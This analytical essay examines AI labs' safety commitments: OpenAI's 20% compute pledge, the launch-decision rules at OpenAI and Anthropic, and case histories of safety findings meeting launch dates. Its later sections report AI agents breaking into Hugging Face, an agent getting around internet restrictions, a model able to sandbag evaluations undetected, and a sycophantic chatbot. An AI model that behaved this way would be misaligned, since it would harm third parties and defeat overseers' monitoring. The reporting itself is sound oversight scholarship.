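The assumption of tripling is close to what happened. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), a post by OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes how the company's compute and revenue grew together. Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* gives her figures for compute as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 40 megawatts, which was 6.7% of the total in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025. A twentieth is 10 megawatts, which was 1.7% in 2024 and 0.5% in 2025. The true shares were probably smaller, because gigawatts measure electricity and newer chips do more computing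 with the same power. If OpenAI reached 0.2 gigawatts only at the end of 2023, it had less compute in July, when it made the promise, and the shares were smaller still.

The team existed almost entirely within the first year, so the reported 1% to 2% should be compared with the first column. It is at most a tenth of what a fifth of C would require, and at most two fifths of what a twentieth would. Growth during the year narrows the gap slightly. If capacity tripled steadily, it reached about 2.5C by May 2024, and 1% to 2% of that is 2.5% to 5% of C. The team might therefore have been getting a twentieth of C by the end, but only if its share was at the very top of the reported range.

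The team still had a lot of compute in absolute terms. One or two percent of 0.2 gigawatts is 2 to 4 megawatts, enough to run perhaps 1,400 to 2,900 H100 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. For a team of 25, that is roughly 60 to 110 chips per person, more than most university researchers have, although this team's chips were older and slower than H100s. The promised 40 megawatts would have run about 28,000 H100s.

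The potential loss of revenue helps explain why executives were reluctant to hand over the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* reported that Friar "firmly believes" more compute would have brought in more revenue. On her figures, OpenAI earned roughly $10 billion a year for each gigawatt in 2023, 2024 and 2025. At that rate, 40 megawatts corresponds to $400 million of revenue a year, and a fifth of the 2025 total, 380 megawatts, to nearly $4 billion. These are crude averages and don't show what OpenAI would have lost by moving chips to safety research. But they suggest that a company short of compute had a strong reason to prefer the readings of the promise that required less compute, and no reason to settle in public which reading was right.

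### Was the compute going to come later?

The best defence of OpenAI's conduct towards the team is to read the promise as back-loaded, with most of the compute due late in the four years. This reading fits the reported share and the research plan, which called for huge amounts of compute only after the team had built an automated researcher. A sensible manager might well have given 25 people a modest amount of compute in 2023 and saved the rest. The four years run until July 2027, so on this reading OpenAI has not yet missed its deadline.

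But there is little sign that anybody at OpenAI was following a back-loaded plan. Kahn's source said that the team never learned which interpretation applied. If the large allocation was due in 2026, Murati had no reason to call the commitment unrealistic, and she could have told Leike when to expect the compute. OpenAI then dissolved the team that would have used it. A back-loaded promise depends on the company still wanting to do the work in the final year, so it needs a published schedule more than a promise spread evenly over the years does.

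Delay also makes a fixed amount of compute a much smaller share of the company's capacity. In the illustration, OpenAI's capacity in the fourth year is 27 times C. On this reading, it could deliver the whole promised fifth of C by giving alignment researchers all its machines for less than three days that year. But the results would come too late to affect how OpenAI trained its models in 2024 and 2025.

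### OpenAI's account

Altman and Brockman answered Leike's posts within days. They thanked him for his work and said OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn described their approach as putting much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about how to make future models safe. A reasonable argument for this approach is that researchers can run experiments on a model that exists. It was also a change from July 2023, when OpenAI said that its existing alignment techniques would not work on superintelligence and that it needed breakthroughs. The passages Kahn quotes do not mention the 20%.

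In a letter dated 22 July 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024), Brian Schatz and four other senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They also asked what steps it was taking if it did, and what percentage it was dedicating if it did not.

The senators' question was well meant but badly drafted. It left out "secured to date", which made the promise larger than the original, and it replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general, which made the promise looser. It also requested a percentage only if the answer was no, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered yes. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), Kwon told the senators that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over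 multiple years. According to the letter, OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team.

Altman repeated this in public on 1 August. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*, he wrote that, "as we said last july", OpenAI had committed "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts "across the entire company".

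OpenAI's July announcement only partly supports the company's position. The longer version of the promise dedicates the compute to a problem rather than to a team, and the next sentence says that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. Leike was also careful about this on AXRP, where he first described the compute as going "to this effort" and then rephrased it as going to the effort of alignment. Critics who say that OpenAI promised all of the compute to the Superalignment team are relying on the announcement's opening paragraph and ignoring the rest.

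However, the problem that OpenAI named was superintelligence alignment. OpenAI described the new team's research as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias. A filter that stops ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice falls under that existing work, so counting it towards the 20% would treat work that the company was already doing as the extra work it had promised.

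The most natural reading is therefore that OpenAI owed the compute to research on aligning superintelligence, wherever in the company people did it. On this reading, OpenAI could have kept the pledge only if other teams were using a great deal of compute on that problem. If the Superalignment team had 2% of the company's compute in the first year and the pledge required 20%, other teams needed to use nine times as much as the group that OpenAI called its chief bet. Even if the pledge required only 5% that year, they needed to use one and a half times as much. OpenAI has not pointed to any such work, and it is hard to believe that the alignment researchers would not have noticed it.

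The company-wide reading also makes the promise very easy to keep if the base stays fixed at 2023. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's newer safety monitors add about 20% to the compute of the activity they check. This 20% is unrelated to the 20% in the 2023 pledge. But suppose that OpenAI had monitored 200 megawatts of model activity in 2025, about a tenth of its capacity. The monitors would have used 40 megawatts, equal to a fifth of the company's total capacity in 2023. OpenAI could therefore have met the loosest version of its promise without doing any research on superintelligence.

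### How the wording drifted

Almost everybody who repeated the promise changed it a little. South China Morning Post reported in July 2023 that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include chips the company had yet to buy. Tech Brew wrote of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI was imprecise too. An OpenAI safety page, copied by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, contains the phrase "committing 20% of our compute", and Altman's post of August 2024 also didn't specify which compute the 20% referred to.

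Most of these shorter versions make the promise sound bigger than it was. OpenAI's compute roughly tripled each year, so a fifth of its 2025 total was more than nine times a fifth of its 2023 total. The company got credit for the larger promise but could fall back on the smaller one if anyone asked for an accounting. This may not have been deliberate, since "20% of our compute" is easier to say. But OpenAI passed up several chances to correct the impression, including a letter to five senators.

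### What a checkable pledge would specify

OpenAI could have avoided nearly all of this by adding a few sentences to its promise in July 2023. For example, it could have promised that in every quarter until July 2027, it would devote at least 5% of all the compute it used, measured in H100-equivalent hours, to research on aligning AI smarter than people.

The most important detail is what the percentage is a percentage of, because that determines whether the promised compute grows with the company. A share of the compute the company has at any given time grows automatically. A company that can't predict its growth may reasonably prefer to promise a fixed amount, but then it should announce that amount, such as "forty megawatts for four years", because a percentage is easier to misunderstand. The company should also state whether "secured" compute includes chips it has only ordered, since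 capacity under contract can be several times what is running.

A quarterly minimum would have settled the dispute over back-loading within a few months, while the team still existed and could object. If the research plan calls for more compute later, the company can publish a schedule of rising minimums. It also needs a rule for what happens to the compute if it reorganises the team, since otherwise it can end the obligation by dissolving the team.

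Counting H100-equivalents prevents a company from meeting its target with a warehouse of old chips, but it doesn't guarantee that safety researchers can run the newest model. To guarantee that, the pledge would have to give them the same generation of chips as capability researchers and the same priority in the queue. The team should be free to lend back chips it can't use, because forcing 25 people to use a fifth of a company's compute would be wasteful. The record would still show that the company had offered them the compute.

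A company can promise compute to a named team or to a type of research. Promising it to a type of research lets other groups contribute, which OpenAI said it wanted, but somebody has to decide which projects qualify, and the company has an interest in counting more of them. A promise to a named team is much easier to check, because an auditor can read the team's usage from the company's job logs without classifying every project, which Dean and Larsen's accounting system would require.

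That auditor should be an outsider who can see those logs and publish the result without the company's permission. Neither OpenAI nor its critics have given the public such an audit, so the best available figure for OpenAI's promise still comes from four anonymous people. The base and period are clearer in Anthropic's measurement of 6% for one week in July 2026 than in OpenAI's pledge, but the measurement doesn't commit Anthropic to anything in other weeks.

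## Who is allowed to stop a launch

Companies publish their rules for stopping a launch, so these are easier to check than OpenAI's compute pledge. OpenAI and Anthropic both give the chief executive a central role in the decision, but they differ in how much power anyone else has over it.

If safety staff can only advise, an executive can hear their objections and launch anyway. If they have a veto, they can block the launch. They could also have the power to delay a launch until a particular test is finished. To use that power, they only have to show that nobody knows yet whether the model is dangerous, which is often all they can show a few days before a launch.

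### OpenAI: an advisory group, a chief executive and a board committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two danger levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new way for such harm to happen. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

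OpenAI's staff prepare the evidence. They compile test results in a Capabilities Report and describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. (Which staff do this is in some dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.)

The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether a model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", meaning slower work such as laboratory studies. It then judges the safeguards, and can recommend the launch, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. Under the framework, the group should keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is slightly at odds with its purpose of raising objections.

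The group only gives advice. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The framework also lets leadership decide without the group, so the group can't "filibuster" a launch by asking for one more test. Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so a member who objects too often may not be reappointed.

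Giving one person the final decision makes it clear who is accountable. A committee could otherwise block a product by stalling indefinitely, without ever taking responsibility for a verdict. But a launch requires "sufficient" safeguards, and the person who decides what is sufficient also runs the business.

The main check on that person is the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured firmer commitments from OpenAI, which needed them not to object to its plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders).

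Under the terms listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's safety and security committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors get. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

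OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This seems stronger than a power to halt, because a company that needs approval has to wait for an answer. But the memorandum leaves the terms to a separate contract between the nonprofit and the company, and describes the right as consistent with existing practice. The framework in force at the time described a committee that reviews decisions but did not require it to approve each launch. It is therefore unclear whether every launch needs the committee's approval or the committee can only block launches it objects to.

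Either way, the committee has a veto on paper, but no agreement can make it willing to use that veto. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, welcomed the rule on directors' duties as a critical foundation for the other safeguards. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The agreements do little to address his objection. They require only two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, so all the others can sit on both.

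Neither side can end the California agreement alone, and disputes over it go to the San Francisco Superior Court. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, sued OpenAI in that court in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. But according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the lawsuit claims public nuisance and unfair competition, not breach of the agreement. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

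OpenAI's framework also requires protections against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High hacking ability. A safety review now precedes internal use, but the Safety Advisory Group may have no part in it, since OpenAI wrote only that such determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. Advance approval can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, once some employees were using it, failed in ways its tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

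At OpenAI, the people who answer monitoring alarms have the strongest published power to stop an activity. The monitoring system's highest-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if nobody has proved that it is dangerous. The Preparedness Framework does not make stopping the default for launches.

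### Anthropic: two people and a rewritten policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) leaves the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Internal experts first draft a Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually seeks comments from outsiders. The two of them then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint some of the board's members.

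The officer has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group. The officer's duties include approving relevant decisions about developing and deploying models, which amounts to a veto if the company can't proceed without that approval. But the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy. This helps an officer who wants to block a launch, but it also means that one who would rather avoid the argument can usually find a reading that makes objecting unnecessary.

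A Risk Report needs explicit approval from the board and the Trust only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the case for going ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger that other companies' models already pose. The Trust can also request an outside review of any Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers can criticise the company in public, but they can't block a launch.

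Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model at the time. For internal use, the analysis can come after staff have started using the model. Anthropic must publish it within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks, of misalignment or of automating AI research, than any it has analysed. The next Risk Report must discuss how the company decided to use the model. The officer's duty to approve "relevant" deployments may cover some internal launches, but the policy doesn't specify which.

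Employees are a further check. At least 200 of them see each Risk Report unredacted. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on these anonymous reports.

Until 24 February 2026, these procedures enforced a stricter commitment by Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. From 2024, Anthropic also had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the dangerous thresholds, so uncertainty counted against the model. The February revision separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic hopes to advance those recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

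The lists can differ widely. For a model that could replace the rare specialists needed to create a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers. It also replaced detailed lists of future safeguards, which it had found too rigid, with a published roadmap of goals it describes as "not hard commitments".

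Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it stopped to build safeguards while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This argument is serious, but Anthropic also wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before anything forced it to. A defender could answer that it is better to rewrite rules calmly in advance than in the middle of a crisis. But the 2024 version already covered this situation in a footnote, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a reckless rival made Anthropic's own contribution to the risk small. The revision made that exception much broader.

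The revision did add the Risk Reports, the provisions for outside review and the rule about marginal risk. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the reports let Anthropic signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. Such a statement would be more candid than what most companies offer, but it would not stop a launch.

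| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Staff, in Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Internal experts, in a Risk Report |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal critics and, usually, outside experts |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else can stop a release | Safety and Security Committee; nonprofit board | Board and Trust, by withholding approval when marginal risk plays a major role |
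| Internal use | Safety review beforehand | Officer approves "relevant" deployments; published analysis may follow |
| Power to delay until a test is finished | None for the advisory group if leadership wants to proceed | None written down, though the officer can withhold approval |

The 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI contain less detail about who decides. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, a model that reaches a dangerous capability level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release. Google DeepMind extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

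Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gives the decision on whether to release a model to a leadership team, which can approve it, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta would not release a model that it rated high-risk, and would stop developing one that it rated critical. xAI's framework of August 2025 relied more on numbers. xAI aimed for its models to lie less than half the time on a standard honesty test. It also planned to make particular employees responsible for particular risks. A numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a committee does, but only if the test measures the right thing and somebody has to act on the result.

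### An unresolved test three days before launch

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Friday. On Tuesday, biologists testing it report that it might be able to help an expert team design a dangerous new pathogen. Its scores on the automated tests are just under the warning level, the biologists disagree with one another, and a laboratory study that could settle the matter would take three weeks.

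At OpenAI, the result goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the model might be Critical. Under the framework, the group can conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, because the automated scores are below the warning level, or it can ask for the three-week study. The framework requires holistic judgement and doesn't specify which way the group should lean when the evidence is unclear.

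OpenAI has tended to be cautious in the past. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 written to satisfy new laws, reports that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it did so again on the night of 6 August, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. The company announced this the next day and paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. But Astra's release was still four weeks away, which made caution much easier than it would have been with three days left.

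The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model classified as Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. This is a good rule if staff classify models honestly, but it gives everyone who wants to launch soon a strong reason to argue that the model is only High. If the group still recommends waiting, the chief executive can overrule it. The Safety and Security Committee could then halt the release, provided that it hears about the dispute before the launch. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" but sets no deadline for management to tell it about a disputed result.

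At Anthropic, the same report would reach the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive. They would first have to judge whether the new model is significantly more capable than those the company has already analysed, since that determines whether Anthropic must publish an analysis of the model's risks at launch. They would then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold for novel biological weapons, which is similar but not identical to OpenAI's.

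Whether the model has crossed the threshold matters less at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because Anthropic's own plan would not require a halt even if it had. The plan would require broader protections and work with policymakers. If the company could extend its classifiers by Friday, the two could approve the launch before the laboratory study was finished. The uncertain result would most clearly fail the standard of a strong argument that attackers won't become significantly more dangerous, but that standard is a recommendation for the industry. Under the 2024 policy, the company would have needed to show that the model was sufficiently far from the threshold, which it could hardly do while its own biologists disagreed.

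The officer could still refuse. The board and the Trust would get a vote if the case for launching relied heavily on the claim that rival models can already do the same thing. But the people making that case could rely on the company's own safeguards instead, which would not require a vote. The Trust could ask for an outside review, but Anthropic gives reviewers 30 days to comment and does not require the launch to wait for them.

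Under both companies' rules, the unfinished study would stop the launch only if somebody with authority decided that it should. That person would know that marketing, customers and perhaps a competitor's launch are tied to Friday. If the rules instead postponed a launch by default while a question about a catastrophic capability was open, nobody would have to decide to stop it under that pressure. The postponement would need a time limit, because testers could cause delays over questions that turn out to be trivial.

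### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another company has released a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

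Fortune (2025) reported that the clause in OpenAI's framework could allow the company to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release anything above "medium" risk. Safety experts were split over the new framework. The clause is narrower than the news report suggests, because it adjusts the safeguards rather than removing them. But the Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and this requires no public announcement.

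Anthropic starts without an unconditional requirement and tightens its rules in certain circumstances, whereas OpenAI starts with a requirement that it may relax if a rival is careless. Anthropic's main clauses apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is being careful, it will match or exceed their standard, and delay if necessary.

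Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless competitor, the situation that most worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it may pause in other circumstances, and the current policy includes a non-binding statement that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

The case for such clauses starts from the fact that one company's restraint may protect very few people. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, withholding a second, better-guarded model does little to stop an attacker and may push users towards the more dangerous one. The company that holds back also puts itself at a disadvantage. After OpenAI slowed its training in August, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, said that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning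 in the race". And a company with no such clause might abandon its whole framework under pressure, which would be worse than publicly relaxing one part of it.

One argument against them is that small risks add up. Suppose each weakly guarded model adds 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The second company to release one can correctly say that it has added little to the existing risk, and so can the tenth, but by then the yearly chance is about 3%. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the careless rival limits the damage, but the least careful company can still pull everyone else's standards down to just above its own.

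A company would also have to work out what a rival's model can do and how good the rival's hidden safeguards are, at a time when it badly wants to launch. OpenAI's clause requires rigorous confirmation but leaves OpenAI to do the confirming. Anthropic would need approval from its board and the Trust if marginal risk played a major role. That is a better check, although executives would first judge whether the role was major.

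On balance, a rival clause is reasonable when the dangerous capability is already freely available and nobody can withdraw it. The case for one is much weaker when the rival's model is only about to be released, or when the rival could still fix it. A clause that applied only in the first case, and required an outside body to confirm the facts, would keep most of the benefit, but neither company has written one.

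### Who can change the rules

A company can also avoid an inconvenient rule by changing it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides under the usual process. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year but sets no minimum notice for changes, so in principle it could propose, approve and publish one within a day.

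At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board vote makes changes harder than at OpenAI, although the Trust cannot veto them. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so, like OpenAI, it can change its policy without advance notice.

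Anthropic has used this freedom often, revising the policy four times in the 134 days after the February rewrite. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as one that gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews. Others loosened it. In July, for instance, the company stopped promising fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead, citing the sensitivity of some information and its own growth. Earlier, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next tier of models so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that such insiders did not significantly affect the risks the standard addressed. That may well be right, but outsiders had eight days to consider the argument before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

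In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. When it declared Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, two days before release, it still cited the framework announced in April 2025. OpenAI can argue that it had specified the safeguards its framework required, because it had described stronger protections in separate posts. But the framework doesn't specify where the company must describe the safeguards, or who has to agree that they are good enough. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said that a framework to codify this was in preparation.

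The powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are harder to change than either company's framework. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and it can't end the memorandum that requires this notice without the state's consent. However, the memorandum doesn't specify how many days in advance OpenAI must give notice, whereas a change of control of the company requires at least 21 days' notice.

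## What happened when safety findings met a launch date

A company's rules are hard to judge until a launch date is close and somebody has found a problem. In the best-documented conflicts of this sort at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google between 2022 and early 2025, the launch went ahead. In 2026 OpenAI delayed one model, halted training twice and abandoned another model shortly before release.

### A test in India without its safety review

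In 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India. The two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review such releases first, but Microsoft went ahead without the review.

OpenAI's nonprofit board found out about the breach in India by accident. According to a New Yorker passage that thezvi reproduces, an employee pulled board member Tasha McCauley aside as she left a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach". Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said the matter "just was kind of completely ignored".

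When Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI governance researcher, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman denied that it had used GPT-4. The company then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model, and that the joint board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

In 2025, Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal on a related episode from the winter of 2022. Altman told OpenAI's board that the joint safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. These accounts come from interviews, not sworn testimony, but Microsoft's confirmation leaves little doubt that the review was skipped in India. The India case therefore involved a missing review rather than an overruled safety finding.

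### Google's launch of Bard

In March 2023, Google was hurrying to release a chatbot called Bard to compete with ChatGPT. The New York Times reported that two employees who reviewed Google's AI products tried to stop the launch because they believed Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Bloomberg reported that one employee who tried Bard called it "a pathological liar", and that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance group, overruled her team's risk evaluation.

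Gennai disputed this, saying she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the evaluation, listed further risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders from research, product and business. They chose to launch Bard as a limited experiment with disclaimers, and Google said the limits resulted from the internal debate.

Both newspapers relied heavily on unnamed employees, but Google confirmed most of the important points in its reply. The reviewers thought Bard was not ready, and executives trying to catch up with a competitor launched it anyway. The two sides still disagree about whether someone softened the reviewers' objections before the executives saw them.

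### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and for a few days the chatbot became very sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their bad ideas and encouraged their anger. OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, gives an unusually candid account of how the update came to be released.

The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful alone. One rewarded the model in training when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

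The automated tests before launch looked good. So did the A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with everyone else's. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before its release, said that this one "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have quantified their concern, so it had to weigh good metrics against a vague objection. It went with the metrics, and later called this "the wrong call".

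The A/B test favored flattering models because people tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them. Testing more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the old version. It then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them well and the A/B test looked good. The change mattered because it gave testers' judgement some formal weight against a favourable metric.

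Two months later, Altman postponed a different launch, a week before OpenAI was due to release a model that anyone could download and run. He said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and another look at high-risk areas, but he announced no specific finding. Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek summary of TechCrunch's report, says he was cautious because the company can't take a model back once people have downloaded it. The delay had a downside for OpenAI, because the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong downloadable model the day Altman announced it. OpenAI released its own model on 5 August 2025, about three weeks late.

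### The Hugging Face breach and the GPT-6 Astra delay

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test. OpenAI attributes the breach mainly to a research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that it had built only for internal use and was running with reduced safeguards. The breach also affected how OpenAI handled the models it wanted to launch. It immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use the internet, then decided one by one which runs could safely restart.

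OpenAI also slowed development of GPT-6 Astra, which had no part in the breach, after the finding in early August that it might have Critical hacking ability. OpenAI's announcement of the finding did not name who had raised the concern or who had decided to slow down. From then on, the company monitored every use of Astra that involved tools, including uses outside training and testing. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting, and OpenAI wrote that the tighter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

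OpenAI told reporters that day that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This is a little hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own post, which listed the breach first of two developments that had made the work more urgent. OpenAI had probably already planned some of these measures and adopted them much faster because of the breach.

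Astra launched on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's posts give no original launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long the finding about hacking delayed it. Before the launch, the company improved the model's defences. In a test of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards could catch some of the requests it didn't refuse. Because of the finding, OpenAI also limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers at first. It warned customers that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

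A second finding did not stop the release. OpenAI's tests showed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sandbag, or deliberately do badly on an evaluation, without the monitors noticing. OpenAI wrote in the system card that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Transformer quoted that line along with a public comment by Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI and said he was "very worried" that Astra was already sandbagging on safety tasks it didn't like.

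OpenAI argued for launching anyway on the grounds that alignment is the main protection, monitoring is an extra layer, and Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Putting alignment ahead of monitoring is sensible, but the company judges alignment largely by testing the model and reading its reasoning, so a model that can fool those checks weakens both protections.

Outside testers also reached a different result on alignment. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra strayed from safety rules in its tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had, according to an AFP story in Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*. This suggests that OpenAI's confidence depended on which tests it had run, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's results were wrong, since different tests can rank the same models differently.

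### The September training pause

On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. The contact did no obvious damage, but OpenAI had argued that the run was safe on the assumption that the model could not get online.

The monitoring system flagged the incident within 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it kept going. Staff had the power to stop it but were confused about whether they should. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If this was one of OpenAI's highest-priority alerts, staff took five times as long as the company's 30-minute rule allows.

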